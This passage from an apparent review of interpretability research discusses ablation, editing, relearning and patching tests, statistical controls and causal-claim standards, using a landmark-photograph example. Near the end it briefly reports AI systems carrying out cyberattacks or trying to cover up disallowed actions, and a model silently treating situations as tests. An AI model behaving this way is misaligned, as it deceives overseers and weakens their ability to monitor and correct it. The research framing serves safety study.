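Ablation can refute the difficulty account, but it can't distinguish the two-routes account from the shared-output account, because in both, photographs and names pass through separate components and then shared ones. The accounts differ in whether the fact is stored before or after the paths join.

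Editing can help separate the accounts because they differ about what reaches the shared components. On the shared-output account, these components receive "Argentina" whichever landmark it came from, so an edit there that changed the glacier's country to Chile would also change Aconcagua's. On the two-route account, they receive the landmark's identity, so an edit can change the glacier's country alone.

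This check could still mislead, because some information about the landmark's identity might be passed along with the answer. Training could then add a third record to the shared components that overrides the two old ones. Retraining on other facts might uncover the old records. A stricter check is to retrain the model on the missing facts themselves and see whether it takes as long to learn them as a model that was never trained on them. Shilov and colleagues applied this standard to biology.

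The result is also ambiguous if training changes the model's answer when it is given a landmark's name but not when it is given a photograph. The model may have two records, or training may have blocked the route from names to a single record. Retraining on half of the facts should reopen a blocked route, so the model should then recall the other half by name too. If it can still recall them only from photographs, the single-record account is hard to defend. A defender of that account could reply that training destroyed the link between each name and its landmark, so researchers should check that the model can still answer other questions about the same landmarks by name.

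A real model may share some records and duplicate others. The useful result is therefore a proportion, such as

$$t = \frac{\Delta_{\text{other}}^{\text{target}}-\Delta_{\text{other}}^{\text{related}}}{\Delta_{\text{same}}^{\text{target}}-\Delta_{\text{same}}^{\text{related}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is a drop in accuracy after removal. "Same" and "other" refer to the kind of question that researchers used for the removal and the kind they did not, and the drop on related facts corrects for general damage. If removal really erases records, $t$ should be near 1 for a single store and near 0 for two.

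In Liu and colleagues' forgetting experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B, $t = 9.7/22.7$, or 43%, from pictures to names, and about zero from names to pictures. Adding a retraining stage would help show whether this asymmetry comes from the records or from the routes to them.

### Controls for misleading successes

Each test could give the expected result for reasons unrelated to landmarks. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example in which three common kinds of evidence all looked stronger than they were.

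The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the hint when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the hint.

Finding that a few components account for most of an effect is one kind of evidence, but those components may matter for producing any text. The fair comparison is therefore with random components of the same type in the same layers. In a test of how one model chose its answers, which used a different kind of hint, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 2.85 times as much of the effect as such a random set. For explanations, the ratio was 1.85 on the subset of questions used as the check, below the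 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh required.

Another kind of evidence is that activations change the output when researchers copy them into another run. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the output by 0.194 on the study's scale. The shift was 0.189 when the copied activations came from a run with a hint for a different option, so almost all of the effect was independent of which option the hint was for.

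The third kind is that information is readable. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions that predicted differences between hints very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Removing them had a small effect, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself. This was still clearly more than the effect of random directions matched to the spread of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels that recorded which option each hint had named, and fitted directions to the shuffled data in the same way. Removing these meaningless directions reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The standard was that

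$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

should be below 0.5 even at the top of its confidence interval, where $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ that of the control.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, met this standard for one type of intervention. But that intervention changed the activations nearly three times as much along the real direction as along the shuffled one, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. The size of the change may therefore explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh also stresses that failing a control doesn't show that the model ignores the hint, because the model might use the hint through a path that nobody tested.

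The landmark tests need similar controls. Researchers who search for photograph components should repeat the search after shuffling which questions are labeled as photograph questions, and see how much of the crossover remains. In the swapping test, they should copy activations from photographs of several landmarks and check that the answer follows the landmark. In the editing and relearning tests, they should report how much each procedure changed the weights, since the asymmetry between pictures and names could arise just because one kind of training changed more of the model.

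Photographs and names also differ in how they enter the model, not only in content. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical neuron in a translation model whose training data include only men who are doctors and only doctors who are men. The neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only new kinds of sentences can show which. Similarly, a component that responds to photographs may respond to visual content or to anything that enters through the image encoder. A picture of the written words "Perito Moreno Glacier" would distinguish these possibilities, because it enters as an image but identifies the glacier by name.

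### Passing three tests and failing a fourth

Combining several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one, but they may still fall short together. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke looked for heads that met four conditions:

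- Removing the head harms one kind of task more than the others.
- A probe can read information about the task from the head's activations.
- Restoring the head's normal activations after its removal repairs the damage.
- Copying its activations into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

A head in Qwen2.5-7B that helped with clock times apparently carried general information about the prompt, although it had seemed a good candidate for a specialized component. Removing the group of five heads that it led lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the head's activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke copied its activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209.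 But the rise was 1.338 in a control that kept the operation the same, so the first increase is not good evidence that the head carried an instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations and found no clean transfer. Of nine representative heads and groups of heads, eight met the first three conditions and failed the last. In Llama's digit tasks, for example, restoring one head repaired all the damage, but copying its activations into a different problem changed the score by only 0.001.

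These failures are informative only if the method can detect a transfer when there is one. Quirke tested this with activation patterns known to carry a task. Adding one of these patterns when the prompt was ambiguous raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80%, but the same pattern had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a small network trained for the purpose, the method overrode an explicit instruction, raising the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. But only one of three training runs produced a network with a strong, compact state to move. The heads in the large models may carry no instruction that can be transferred, or the method may be too weak to make one override the prompt.

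The swapping test for landmarks has the same difficulty, because the receiving prompt names a different landmark. A photograph also occupies many more tokens than a name, so researchers have to choose which activations to copy and where to put them. They should show that swaps work from one name to another and from one photograph to another before they treat a failed swap from photograph to name as evidence against a single store. They could also calibrate the test on networks built with one store or two.

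### How certain is a score?

The table describes clear outcomes, but experiments produce percentages from a limited number of trials. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error bounds for such percentages. The researcher must first define the score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. If the number of trials $n$ is fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured average is within

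$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 swaps and a 5% error rate, this is 4.3 percentage points.

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which makes this bound invalid. Replacing $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ gives a bound that holds at every $n$ at once, so they can stop at any time. The margin after 1,000 swaps is then 9.5 points. Choosing the best of many results also requires a correction. If researchers fix 1,000 swaps in advance for each of 30 layers and report the best layer, they can divide the error rate by 30, which widens the original margin from 4.3 to 6.0 points.

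Asiaee also uses a method that gives tighter bounds when scores vary little. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, this method needed 102 trials instead of 1,875 to establish that the circuit recovered at least 90% of the model's normal performance on a name-completion task.

Such bounds don't show that the circuit is the only one. A circuit of three heads met the same standard after 110 trials. The score also depends on which interventions researchers choose. One compressed image network agreed with the original in 99% of trials when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method solves how to estimate a score, but not whether the score identifies the right causal structure.

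### Matching claims to evidence

Whether a score supports a claim depends on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers that used a range of methods. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section.

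The larger audit is weak evidence. Its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main texts, and they agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions informally. The number of papers that treated a good test score as enough to support a causal claim was 19 or 26, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. The smaller audit searched main texts, but Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

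Their recommendation is still sensible. They ask researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. One assumption of the relearning test is that the model can still recognise the landmarks in the photographs after the removal. If it can't, the loss of photograph answers is not evidence about the records. Researchers can check this by asking the model to name each landmark.

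*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how researchers word their conclusions. It distinguishes claims about correlations, the average effects of interventions, and what would have happened on one particular input. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers may show that patching a circuit changes a model's answers, but call it "the" circuit for a task. Joshi and colleagues allow that some of this wording may be a convention of the field.

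They also say that claims about particular inputs are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A network's computation is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, so researchers can remove one component, ask about the same photograph again, and see whether the answer changes. It is much harder to show that no other component could have had the same effect.

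Their advice is still useful for separation claims. The statement "Removing these facts by name lowered photograph accuracy by 12 points on these landmarks" describes the effect of an intervention. The claim that the model has one store also implies that no two-store account could explain the drop, so supporting it requires the other tests as well.

### When prediction and control are enough

People who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, as Méloux and colleagues noted. Two leading research teams have moved in this direction, including one at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems directly and measuring progress by empirical feedback.

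Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their output. Another is the need to investigate why AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

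A tool can be useful without giving the only correct description of a network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Two different descriptions might allow equally good reconstructions. But during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so, and independent methods supported this finding. Agents with the tool also did better than baselines on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

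Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. The objection is good when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. But researchers need to rule out only the rival accounts that predict a different result in the conditions of use, so they don't have to find a unique account. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that the required precision depends on the task, and that editing knowledge requires more precision than steering a model's general behaviour.

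Some separation claims are about prediction and control, so a practical standard can settle them. One such claim is that switching off certain weights removes a model's Spanish and leaves its English intact, which researchers can test much as Shilov and colleagues did. Another is that a model will still give a fact when shown a photograph, even after the fact has been deleted by name. A company can test this on a sample of facts and then decide whether it needs to delete facts using both names and photographs. That decision doesn't depend on whether the model has two records or one that it can no longer reach by name.

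The difference matters if the company promises that the fact is completely gone, because that promise covers questions the company never tried and attempts by other people to retrain the model. Even if its only interest is practical, the company therefore needs evidence that no record of the fact survives, such as the result of a relearning test.

Prediction and control are least helpful for testing claims about format. Learning that a model's record of the glacier is picture-like would not help anyone delete that record, unless the format also helped predict the effects of the deletion, such as which other facts it would damage.
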